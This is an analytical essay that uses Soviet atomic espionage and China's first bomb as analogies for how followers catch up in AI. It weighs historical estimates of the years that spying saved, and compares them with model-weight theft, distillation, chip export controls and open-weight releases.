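# Soviet atomic espionage and China's 1964 bomb as analogies for catching up in AI

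## The two bomb programmes and the question they raise for AI

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States, using an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. China exploded its first on 16 October 1964, about five years after the Soviet Union stopped helping it to build one. Both programmes raise the question of whether a follower in a technological rivalry needs the leader's secrets or only needs to know that the technology works. Here, a secret is information about the method that the leader tries to withhold, and a demonstration is public proof that something can be done, without the method.

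The question matters for AI because Americans disagree about whether their country should slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for development slow enough for safety measures to keep up. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposed such calls on the ground that the United States must not lose its lead over China. Others reply that the followers depend on the leader. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes that case, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a rough estimate that Chinese developers, now six or seven months behind, would be about twice as far behind if they had no American work to follow. If that is right, a pause by the leader would leave its followers with less to copy. But if followers need only proof that something can be done, a pause would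 withhold only proof of the next step, and they could carry on from what they have already seen.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common and often criticised. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Asking how followers catch up requires a more limited similarity than most of those works need. The comparison depends on what a follower lacks and whether those things pass from leader to follower in similar ways.

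### What a bomb project needs

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, some of which split further nuclei, and in a large enough quantity of the right material this chain reaction sustains itself. The smallest such quantity is the critical mass, and material that can sustain the reaction is called fissile. Manhattan Project scientists chose two fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, because both split readily, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) explains.

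Uranium-235 and plutonium are both hard to get. Both start with uranium ore, and only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in mass, in very large plants. The alternative is to run natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically. The United States did both during the war, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. A project also needs a bomb design, an industry that can supply electricity, pure materials and precise parts, and people trained in physics, chemistry, metallurgy and explosives.

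There are two basic designs. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass. Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, worked this way. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Little Boy and Fat Man*, it held about 140 pounds of uranium, and the roughly 1.4 per cent that fissioned produced an explosion equal to 15,000 tons of TNT. The design was wasteful but simple. The National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons* notes that field tests of the prototype had eased the designers' doubts, and that they saw no need for a full-scale test before using the bomb.

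Plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. Plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons, which start the chain reaction while the two pieces are still approaching each other, and the bomb blows itself apart before much of the material has fissioned. The Los Alamos laboratory therefore had to abandon Thin Man, its planned plutonium gun. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not want to waste the money and time already spent on plutonium. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*, the scientists turned to a different method within days of learning of the problem.

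That method was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a core of fissile material detonate together and squeeze it inward. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so a core at twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much material to sustain the reaction. Implosion is faster than the gun method and needs less fissile material, but it is much harder to get right because the explosives have to compress the core evenly from all sides.

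| Date | Event | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico | Plutonium, implosion |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima | Uranium, gun-type |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet test | Plutonium, implosion |
| 1959–60 | The Soviet Union ends its aid to the Chinese programme | |
| 16 October 1964 | First Chinese test | Uranium, implosion |

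Both followers thus began with the harder design, though with different fissile material. How much a stolen or donated design helped them depends on the bottleneck, the step that determines when the whole project finishes. An early design brings the test forward if the engineers would otherwise have been waiting for one, but not if they are waiting for plutonium.

The dates give a first measure of the catch-up lag, the time between the leader's first success and the follower's matching success. Counted from Trinity, it was a little over four years for the Soviet Union and a little over nineteen for China. These figures are not directly comparable because China started much later. Soviet intelligence had heard of British and American interest in a bomb by September 1941, and the Soviet Union had a small programme running before the war ended. Mao Zedong did not authorise a Chinese bomb until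 January 1955, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). The late start accounts for more than nine years of the fifteen-year difference between the two lags. China tested its bomb nine years and nine months after Mao's decision, and worked without Soviet help for about the last five of those years.

### What an AI developer needs

A current AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) divides the inputs to a frontier model into algorithms, data and hardware. The hardware supplies compute, the chips and computing time needed to train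 and run a model.

Compute is the closest thing in AI to fissile material. It is physical and expensive, and few places can make the most advanced chips. Several proposals in Hatz's review would control chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for designing and training models, correspond roughly to bomb designs, but they can be far more compact than a set of engineering drawings. Toner, who directs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, says such a secret may be a single sentence in an internal message.

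Model weights have no good nuclear counterpart. A leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes, and anyone who copies the file has the model without needing the specialist team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief needs compute only to run the model or build on it, whereas a country that stole the drawings of Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, still had to make the plutonium. In this respect, the bomb cases probably understate how much theft can help a follower in AI.

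### Six ways of helping a follower

A follower can gain from a leader through demonstration, publication, theft, willing assistance, materials, and the movement of trained people. The leader gives some of this help deliberately and would stop some of it if it could.

The US Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* points out that the theoretical possibility of an atomic bomb was never a secret. News of the discovery of fission spread quickly from Berlin, though most physicists may at first have thought an explosive chain reaction unlikely. Hiroshima removed the doubt about the physics and about whether an enormous industrial investment would produce anything. One earlier, weaker signal was that papers on fission had stopped coming out of Britain and the United States. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed this and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

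The counterpart in AI is the announcement or release of a model that does something new. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning model", a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a "four minute mile" effect may contribute to such cases, with developers putting real effort into something once another has shown that it can be done. The parallel with Hiroshima is imperfect because rivals can question a released model and study its answers, whereas a distant observer learns little from an explosion about how the bomb was built.

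Rivals also learn part of the method from published work. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that described the work in general terms and left out the most sensitive details. Soviet engineers used it as a guide to the problems they would have to solve. AI developers publish research papers and technical reports, and both leaders and followers learn from them. Epoch AI points out that the companies with the most compute can also copy from smaller rivals, especially those that release their models openly, and that they still follow the academic literature.

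Soviet theft from the Manhattan Project is the best-known of the six cases. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on detailed information about weapon design, and Theodore Hall, another physicist there, independently supplied material that confirmed it. The Department of Energy calls the first Soviet device "virtually identical in design" to the one tested at Trinity and estimates that espionage saved the Soviets 12 to 18 months or more, a figure that historians dispute. AI companies have also had secrets stolen, though the thefts disclosed so far have been smaller. Toner lists an intruder who took information about OpenAI's methods from its internal messages in 2023, and Linwei Ding, a Google employee who was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

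Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is hard to classify as theft, because companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic reported in 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose, against its terms of service. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that a distiller never needs access to the weights, so the defences that protect them do not stop it. A distiller learns to build a model roughly by paying to use one, and nobody could have learned to build an atomic bomb that way. How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is in dispute. Toner doubts that it is the main reason they keep up, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that their progress would not slow substantially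 if they lost access to American models.

The Soviet Union willingly helped China. Under agreements of 1955 and 1957, it trained Chinese scientists, helped to build nuclear sites and promised a prototype bomb, which it never delivered. The nearest AI counterpart is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. A developer that releases one provides something like the promised prototype, but to everybody rather than to a single ally. The help also comes from a different side. In the 1950s the more advanced country gave it, whereas in AI most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed.

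A leader can also supply materials or try to deny them. During the war the United States and Britain began buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore, partly to keep it from other countries. The Soviet Union, by contrast, agreed to supply China with reactors and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. For AI the materials are mainly chips. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies may buy, and some get round them by smuggling chips or renting computing time abroad. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about sixteen to one. Training data is also a material. ChinaTalk points out that specialised datasets sold to leading companies at a premium often go on wider sale months later for much less.

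Trained people carry tacit knowledge, which is skill they learn by practice or from one another and never fully write down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Qian Sanqiang, whom some call the father of the Chinese bomb, worked in Paris for over a decade under the nuclear physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie before he returned to Beijing in 1948. AI researchers often change employers and countries, and Toner says that they frequently take algorithmic secrets with them. As with publication, knowledge also flows from followers to leaders this way. Epoch AI notes that researchers leave smaller laboratories for the companies with the most compute.

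### Why the two cases are not a clean pair

The difference between the Soviet and Chinese programmes does not measure what secrets are worth, because both programmes had access to secrets and both had other help. The Soviet programme had stolen designs, but it also had the demonstration at Hiroshima, the Smyth Report, and uranium and specialists taken from defeated Germany. By the time China tested its bomb in 1964, four other countries had successfully tested theirs. The Chinese programme employed scientists who had trained in the West, and before it worked alone it had several years of willing assistance from the Soviet Union, including explanations of how to build a bomb.

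When Soviet help ended, China lost the promised prototype and any further instruction. It kept the sites that Soviet engineers had helped to build and whatever its own scientists had learned from those engineers. The next five years are therefore evidence about a follower that had lost its help, rather than one that never had any. Both the Soviet and Chinese programmes had more to work with than the knowledge that a bomb could be built.

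## Estimates of the years that spying saved the Soviet Union

Between 1945 and 1949, American generals, scientists and intelligence analysts forecast when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and nearly all of them named a date that was too late. After the Soviet test, officials, historians and veterans of the Soviet programme estimated how much later it would have come without the spies. These estimates are a better guide than the forecasts to how much time spying saved, although they rest mostly on informed judgement.

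### What the forecasters expected

General Groves, who had access to every part of the Manhattan Project, gave three different forecasts in the autumn of 1945 of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he told War Department officials that the Soviet Union would need three years to develop the scientific knowledge and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and more likely 20.

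*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, traces these long forecasts to Groves's low opinion of Soviet engineers and of the war-wrecked Soviet economy. Groves also knew, unlike most forecasters, that an organisation he controlled had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium.

Several physicists came closer. Many had met Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable of solving the physics as the scientists at Los Alamos. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might take six years to build a bomb. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz weighed each country's incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium, and estimated five years, or about 1951. Two of the best-informed physicists did much worse. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the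 Soviets needed at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote the same year that they would not have one for a long time to come, which he admitted in 1954 had been a bad guess.

In October 1946, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would produce its first atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks that the CIA's estimates had become more precise and less accurate. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer with its estimate of January 1951.

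| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Late 1947 | Nearly 2 years early |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years late |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | 3 years late or more |
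| Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months late |
| CIA, earliest date | July 1948 | Mid-1950 | 10 months late |
| CIA, most probable date | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years late |

Some forecasters also had institutional reasons to prefer an earlier or later date. Gordin notes that the new US Air Force, which would deliver any American bombs, favoured an early date. The Navy favoured a later one, perhaps because it feared atomic weapons would make it obsolete, and both services could find evidence for their views.

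### Why the missed forecasts do not measure the spying

Subtracting 1949 from a forecast date is an unreliable way to estimate the years that spying saved, because the result depends on which forecast is used. The CIA's forecast of 1953, which made no allowance for espionage, gives nearly four years. Groves's Senate testimony gives 11 to 16 years, and Bethe and Seitz's forecast gives about two. Vandenberg's forecast gives a negative number, which would mean that spying delayed the bomb.

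Using the Soviet programme's own forecast would also give a negative number of years saved. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, had seen the stolen material and at first promised a bomb by 1947, according to *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Atomic Heritage Foundation's interview with the historian. The test came about two years after that date. But a forecast can be wrong for many reasons, and misjudging the effect of spying is only one of them.

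Stalin's power over the economy, which did not come from stolen designs, explains much of the American error. Gordin points out that Groves correctly identified the main obstacles: the shortage of uranium, the state of heavy industry and the needs of civilians. Groves did not foresee how much of an impoverished economy Stalin would devote to the bomb. Stalin could sacrifice civilian needs without facing unrest, and he took factories from Central and Eastern Europe to supply the chemical industry that the project required. Holloway cites official Soviet figures for 1951 that show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way.

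The forecasters also meant different things by having a bomb. They might mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, carrying out a first test, building a stockpile or being able to strike the United States. Vandenberg estimated that Russia would need two years to "work out this atom science", while the CIA's first estimate was for a bomb that had reached the production stage. Gordin thinks this vagueness helps explain why so many people settled on five years, and why those who said five years in 1945 could say it again in 1947 and 1949.

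Gordin writes that none of these forecasts explicitly took espionage into account, and that even Groves, who knew most about it, seems not to have considered it. Steury's account differs slightly for the CIA, whose analysts did consider stolen information but concluded that the Soviet lack of rich uranium ore cancelled out any benefit from it. They still held this view in July 1950, nearly a year after the Soviet test and several months after Britain had jailed Fuchs.

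Much of the error in the CIA analysts' forecast came from their confidence about Soviet uranium supplies. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than they thought Soviet mines could support. They trusted pre-war geological surveys over the calcium evidence, and in June 1947 they concluded that January 1950 was the earliest conceivable date for a single Soviet bomb. Had they made better use of the Bitterfeld source, they might have predicted an earlier date even without knowing about Fuchs's spying.

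The analysts filled the gaps in their evidence with American experience, which was a poor guide to how quickly a follower could build a bomb. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, finds that many of the estimates drew only on the American and German programmes and used no Soviet evidence. Steury adds that the American timetable did not account for published information, captured German scientists, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. The CIA's four-year error therefore combines the effects of demonstration, publication and theft with a mistake about uranium and another about Stalin, and the forecasts cannot be used to separate them.

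### Judgements made after the test

American officials gave the first estimates of how much time the spies had saved. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave a magazine interview about Fuchs, which the Wanganui Chronicle reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw Dean's commission, issued a long staff study, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951).

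Soviet veterans began to speak much later, as official secrecy loosened. Flerov, the physicist who had written to Stalin in 1942, gave interviews in 1989 to the writer of a book on Fuchs, and Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts them. In May 1993 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed rival accounts of who deserved credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) defended the physicists in *The Khariton version*. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), by a journalist at the Moscow newspaper *Izvestia*, presented material from Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky of the Russian intelligence services. Holloway published his history, *Stalin and the Bomb*, in 1994. That year the Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists, put the time saved by spying at about two years "according to some estimates", which it did not name.

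| Who | Date | Judgement | Evidence | Assumed counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean | 1950 | 1 to 2 years saved | Fuchs's knowledge of how to make the bomb | No Fuchs |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1951 | At least 18 months saved | What four men knew or could have learned | None of the four |
| Flerov | 1989 | 1 to 2 years at most; later, 18 months to 2 years | His own work on the bomb | No spying |
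| Khariton and Smirnov | 1993 | Soviet physicists made the bomb | Khariton's experience as chief designer | The argument was over credit |
| Barkovsky | 1993 | Intelligence had a part in the bomb | Unpublished intelligence material | The argument was over credit |
| Holloway | 1994 | A bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying | Archives and interviews | No intelligence about the American bomb |
| Federation of American Scientists | 1994 | About 2 years saved | Unnamed estimates | No Western scientists passing secrets |
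| Gordin | 2009 | Possibly no time saved | The work of checking the stolen data | No stolen data |

The Joint Committee explained its reasoning most fully, but the basis for its estimate was weak. It judged that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. But the United States had undamaged industry and plenty of uranium. A country short of both might gain more from such information, because it would have fewer resources to spare for mistakes, or less, because it would still have to wait for the uranium.

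The committee's best example has a similar weakness. The United States had built three kinds of plant for separating uranium-235, and Fuchs had worked on the theory behind the one that proved far better than the others. His information could therefore have spared the Soviets some expensive mistakes. But their first bomb, tested in August 1949, used plutonium, so savings in uranium separation might have hastened it only indirectly, by freeing people and money for other work.

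The list of spies is also doubtful. Alongside Fuchs, the committee counted Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Canada; David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos; and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist. Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the test, so whatever he took with him came too late for the first bomb. The committee thought he might have been passing secrets since 1943, but had no proof. It did not count Theodore Hall, the second physicist to pass on the implosion design, whose role became public only in the 1990s. Its figure of 18 months is for the Soviet atomic programme as a whole, and the committee did not say how much of the gain applied to the first test.

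Dean's estimate raises a different problem because it concerns Fuchs alone. He said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs had known as much as they did. But Hall had also supplied the design, so without Fuchs the Soviets would still have known about implosion, though with less detail and confirmation. One to two years is easier to defend as an estimate for all the spies together than for Fuchs alone.

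Later accounts disagree on Holloway's figure, with some giving one to two years and others two to three. The Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of his book, reports that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. The fairest short version is a saving of two to three years, counted in calendar years. In months, the saving ranges from 16, if the test had come in January 1951, to 40, if it had come in December 1952, so the low end also fits the estimate of one to two years.

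The summary attributes the two dates to "the best estimates", which suggests a consensus of informed opinion more than a calculation. In his 2018 interview Holloway said only that the Soviets would have gone more slowly. He did mention that the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and that if it had had some earlier, its first bomb would have been a gun-type weapon. This makes his dates plausible, because a programme that failed to master implosion could have turned to the simpler gun-type design in about 1951. The check is imperfect, since Soviet work on enrichment also benefited from stolen information.

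All the estimates that name a period fall between one year and a little over three, as does the Department of Energy's 12 to 18 months or more. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, partly because the estimates measure different things. Dean's covered one man, the committee's covered four, and Flerov's and Holloway's covered all the spying. The estimates were also not independent, since Dean and the committee worked on the same subject in the same city within five months of each other, and the Federation of American Scientists was repeating other people's figures. Gordin warned about the forecasters that many people giving the same number may have different and even contradictory reasons for it, and that applies to these estimates too.

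The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a little over four years after Trinity. If spying saved between one year and 40 months, the lag without it would have been between five and seven and a half years. That is a considerable difference for a programme that took four years from Stalin's crash order to the test. Flerov's interviewer made a similar point when he compared two years with the three that the Americans had needed to build their bomb. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need decades, but nobody in the table thought it would have taken that long without spies.

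### Credit and blame

Most of these witnesses had something at stake. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could give a large figure without embarrassing itself. It wrote in its foreword that nobody was known to have breached American defences against atomic espionage since mid-1946, when the law creating both the committee and Dean's commission was passed. The earlier failures were those of the Army, which had run the wartime project, and the British, who had vouched for Fuchs. Theft was also a more comfortable explanation for the missed forecasts than the possibility that Americans had underrated Soviet science and industry. The CIA's analysts may have had the opposite motive, since admitting that the spies had helped would have exposed another gap in their forecasts.

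In Moscow, the dispute was over who deserved credit for the bomb. Flerov told his interviewer that the secret police claimed far too much of it and that he wanted recognition for his colleagues. He also admitted that he had never seen any of the stolen information and could not say exactly what had saved time. He knew how hard the scientists had worked, but had little basis for judging how much longer they would have needed without the stolen information.

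Few Soviet scientists could judge how much time spying had saved, because Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from. Many believed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problems. Kurchatov's reputation for scientific intuition owed something to the intelligence reports he held. Holloway recalls that when the extent of the espionage became public, around the end of the Soviet Union, it was awkward for people who thought they had done it all themselves. Intelligence officers knew what they had delivered to the scientists, but delivering a document does not show that anyone used it or that it saved any time.

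In the 1993 dispute, Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the Soviet Union had kept no historical record of the project, and that some members of the secret service may have exaggerated their part in it. They rejected the claim that intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the first Soviet bomb. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* did not take sides, but its new material came from Barkovsky, who was not neutral.

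A year later Pavel Sudoplatov, another former Soviet intelligence officer, went much further and accused Oppenheimer, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr of helping Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists investigated the charges and found them wholly unsubstantiated. The Federation was loyal to the atomic scientists, but the episode is still some reason to be cautious about the officers' larger claims.

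Yulii Khariton is the most useful of the Soviet witnesses. As chief designer of the bomb, he saw some of the intelligence as well as the work that followed. He told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. That admission took some of the credit away from him, so it deserves more weight than Barkovsky's claims for his own intelligence service or Flerov's defence of his colleagues.

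### Whether checking used up the time saved

In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, his 2009 book on the Soviet bomb, Gordin raises the possibility that the spying saved no time. The Soviets could not simply trust the stolen information. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, suspected that it might be a trick to draw the country into enormous and useless spending. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's history in the New York Review of Books, Khariton and his colleagues had to check everything themselves because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Gordin argues that if they repeated much of the Americans' work, it is an open question whether having the answers in advance brought the test forward. He concedes that the answers spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

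The natural reply is that checking a design is easier than inventing one. A team that has the dimensions and materials of an implosion bomb can test whether that arrangement works, while a team without them must first find an arrangement worth testing and may spend months on several that fail. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence had let his scientists bypass many laborious stages of the work. Khariton's remark also supports this view, since copying a bomb to save time made little sense if checking the copy would take as long as designing a new one. But this evidence shows only what the two men expected, and Kurchatov's promise of a bomb by 1947 shows that their expectations about speed could be badly wrong.

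Even on Gordin's terms, the spying probably saved some time, because being more certain that a design would work also meant less risk of delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untested Soviet design had a 50% chance of working the first time and a 50% chance of failing and adding two years. A proven design would save nothing in the first case and two years in the second, or one year on average. Someone who looked only at the case where the untested design worked would conclude that the stolen design had saved no time.

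Certainty also mattered to the scientists, who had reason to fear for their lives if the first test failed, and to the government, which could plan on having a bomb soon. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. On Holloway's dates, the Soviet Union would not yet have tested a bomb by then without spying. Stalin backed the invasion, and some historians believe that the bomb made him more willing to do so.

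Gordin's argument and the reply to it both assume that the design, and not the plutonium, was the bottleneck.

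## What Soviet records show the stolen information did

Documents that Russia has released since the Cold War allow a partial check of that assumption. Between 1998 and 2010, a team under Lev Ryabev, the last head of the ministry that ran Soviet nuclear weapons, published the project's papers in 12 books. *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) traces the ideas behind the bomb through documents from 1939 to 1949. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) covers the Moscow laboratory that Kurchatov founded, and Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Sarov weapons centre, reviews the project as a whole. The Kurchatov Institute and the Sarov centre both grew out of the project and have reason to credit its scientists, so their accounts are more useful for dates and tonnages than for conclusions.

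### From the MAUD report to Hiroshima

Soviet physicists were working on the theory of a bomb before any spy reported on one. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a paper in an open journal on how to calculate critical mass. Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich used it to work out that a bomb would need kilograms of fissile material rather than tons, but Germany invaded in June 1941, before they could publish. Peierls and another refugee, Otto Frisch, had meanwhile drawn on the same paper to reach the same conclusion in a secret memorandum for the British government.

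The British government asked a committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD, to check the memorandum. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was possible, perhaps within two or three years. Churchill decided to build one, and in October Roosevelt approved further American work after a briefing on the findings. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, got the report to Moscow that month, but nobody there acted on it.

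Holloway gives two reasons why the Soviets did not act on the British report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not stop it. Beria also distrusted the London spies because their information seemed too good to be genuine. Britain, which had commissioned the report, and the United States, which had received it from an ally, both acted on it. The Soviets had received it from spies and had to decide whether to believe it.

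Stalin signed the first order nearly a year later, on 28 September 1942, after news of German work on a bomb had reached him by another route. It directed research into whether a uranium bomb was possible. Alexey Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company, has called the work of Soviet intelligence crucial to launching this research, according to TASS (2025). His assessment is fair, but the research was small.

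Kurchatov began reading the intelligence in the autumn of 1942 and took it seriously at once. On 27 November he reported to Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister then responsible, that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and asked for a special government committee that included leading scientists to run the work. He got a laboratory, and Kovalchuk and colleagues list what he had to start with, including 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. In 1944 the laboratory had 100 staff, including support workers.

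In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent a month studying 3,000 new pages of material from abroad. He said they described an unprecedented concentration of scientists and engineers, while the Soviet position was completely unsatisfactory, especially in raw materials. Beria took over the project in December, and it began to move faster. But in May 1945, after Germany's defeat, he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people. Holloway estimates that the whole project then had about 1,000 people, or fewer.

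By the summer of 1945 Moscow had the most valuable of the stolen secrets. Fuchs had moved to Los Alamos in 1944, and in June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Hall had separately reported on implosion. Soviet agents also gave a date for the test, 10 July, which was six days too early. Stalin now had a design and a scientific director who had been asking for more support for almost three years, but he did not order a crash programme until 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

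The decree of 20 August 1945 created a special committee under Beria, much like the one Kurchatov had proposed in 1942. Ten days later the government set up a directorate to manage the new plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. TASS notes that the Russian nuclear industry still dates its foundation from the 1945 decree, not the 1942 order.

This sequence is good evidence that the demonstration moved Stalin to act and that secrets alone had not. The end of the war could also explain the change, since, as Chernyshev points out, victory let the state concentrate on the bomb. But if peace had been enough, Beria and Kurchatov could have asked for much more in May. Stalin learned from Hiroshima both that a bomb worked and that a rival had one and was willing to use it, and the effects of these two lessons are harder to separate. If a country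 he did not fear had tested a bomb in a desert, he would have had the same proof but less reason to hurry.

The demonstration also settled how Soviet scientists would use the stolen plans. *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Higgins's interview with Khariton, describes an argument among the few physicists who saw the American plans in 1945. They were already working on their own design and were reluctant to drop it. The explosions in New Mexico and Japan ended the argument by showing that the American design worked, which made the plans far more valuable.

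### What the information shortened

The intelligence helped Kurchatov decide in 1943 to concentrate on plutonium, after he learned that Enrico Fermi had started a reactor in Chicago the previous December. Chernyshev calls this decision extremely risky, since the Americans were still pursuing enriched uranium by several methods. Plutonium proved the faster route. The Soviet Union had enough for a bomb by mid-1949, but did not master uranium enrichment until 1950 and first tested a bomb containing enriched uranium in 1951.

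Kurchatov insisted on a graphite reactor, while his colleague Abram Alikhanov favoured one that used heavy water. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that graphite was expected to produce plutonium a year earlier than heavy water, and they credit that finding to Soviet experiments and studies of Soviet industry. But Kurchatov also knew that Fermi's reactor had used graphite, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997) says the first Soviet reactor apparently followed the design of an American one at Hanford. Espionage may therefore account for part of the year saved.

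But the Soviet Union would soon have learned which methods had worked even without spies. The Smyth Report of August 1945 explained that the Americans had made plutonium in graphite reactors and had separated uranium on an industrial scale. A Russian edition of 30,000 copies followed in 1946, priced at five roubles. Any engineer could read it, whereas Kurchatov could show the stolen papers to very few people.

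Espionage gave Kurchatov a head start of about two and a half years in choosing a route, compared with a programme that relied on published information, but for most of that time he had almost no uranium. Chernyshev argues that, because of this shortage, even a government decision to speed up the work before August 1945 would hardly have produced the bomb any sooner. The early knowledge probably saved some effort and some false starts in the laboratory, but it could not have saved anything close to two and a half years.

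The Smyth Report left out implosion and the reason the Americans had turned to it, but Fuchs supplied both. He warned that plutonium emits stray neutrons, which had forced Los Alamos to abandon its plutonium gun. This was new to Soviet physicists, who had never had a sample to test. Their cyclotron could make traces of plutonium from September 1944, and Kurchatov received micrograms of it for measurement in December 1947. Without the warning, Soviet physicists might have designed a plutonium gun and discovered only then that it would fail.

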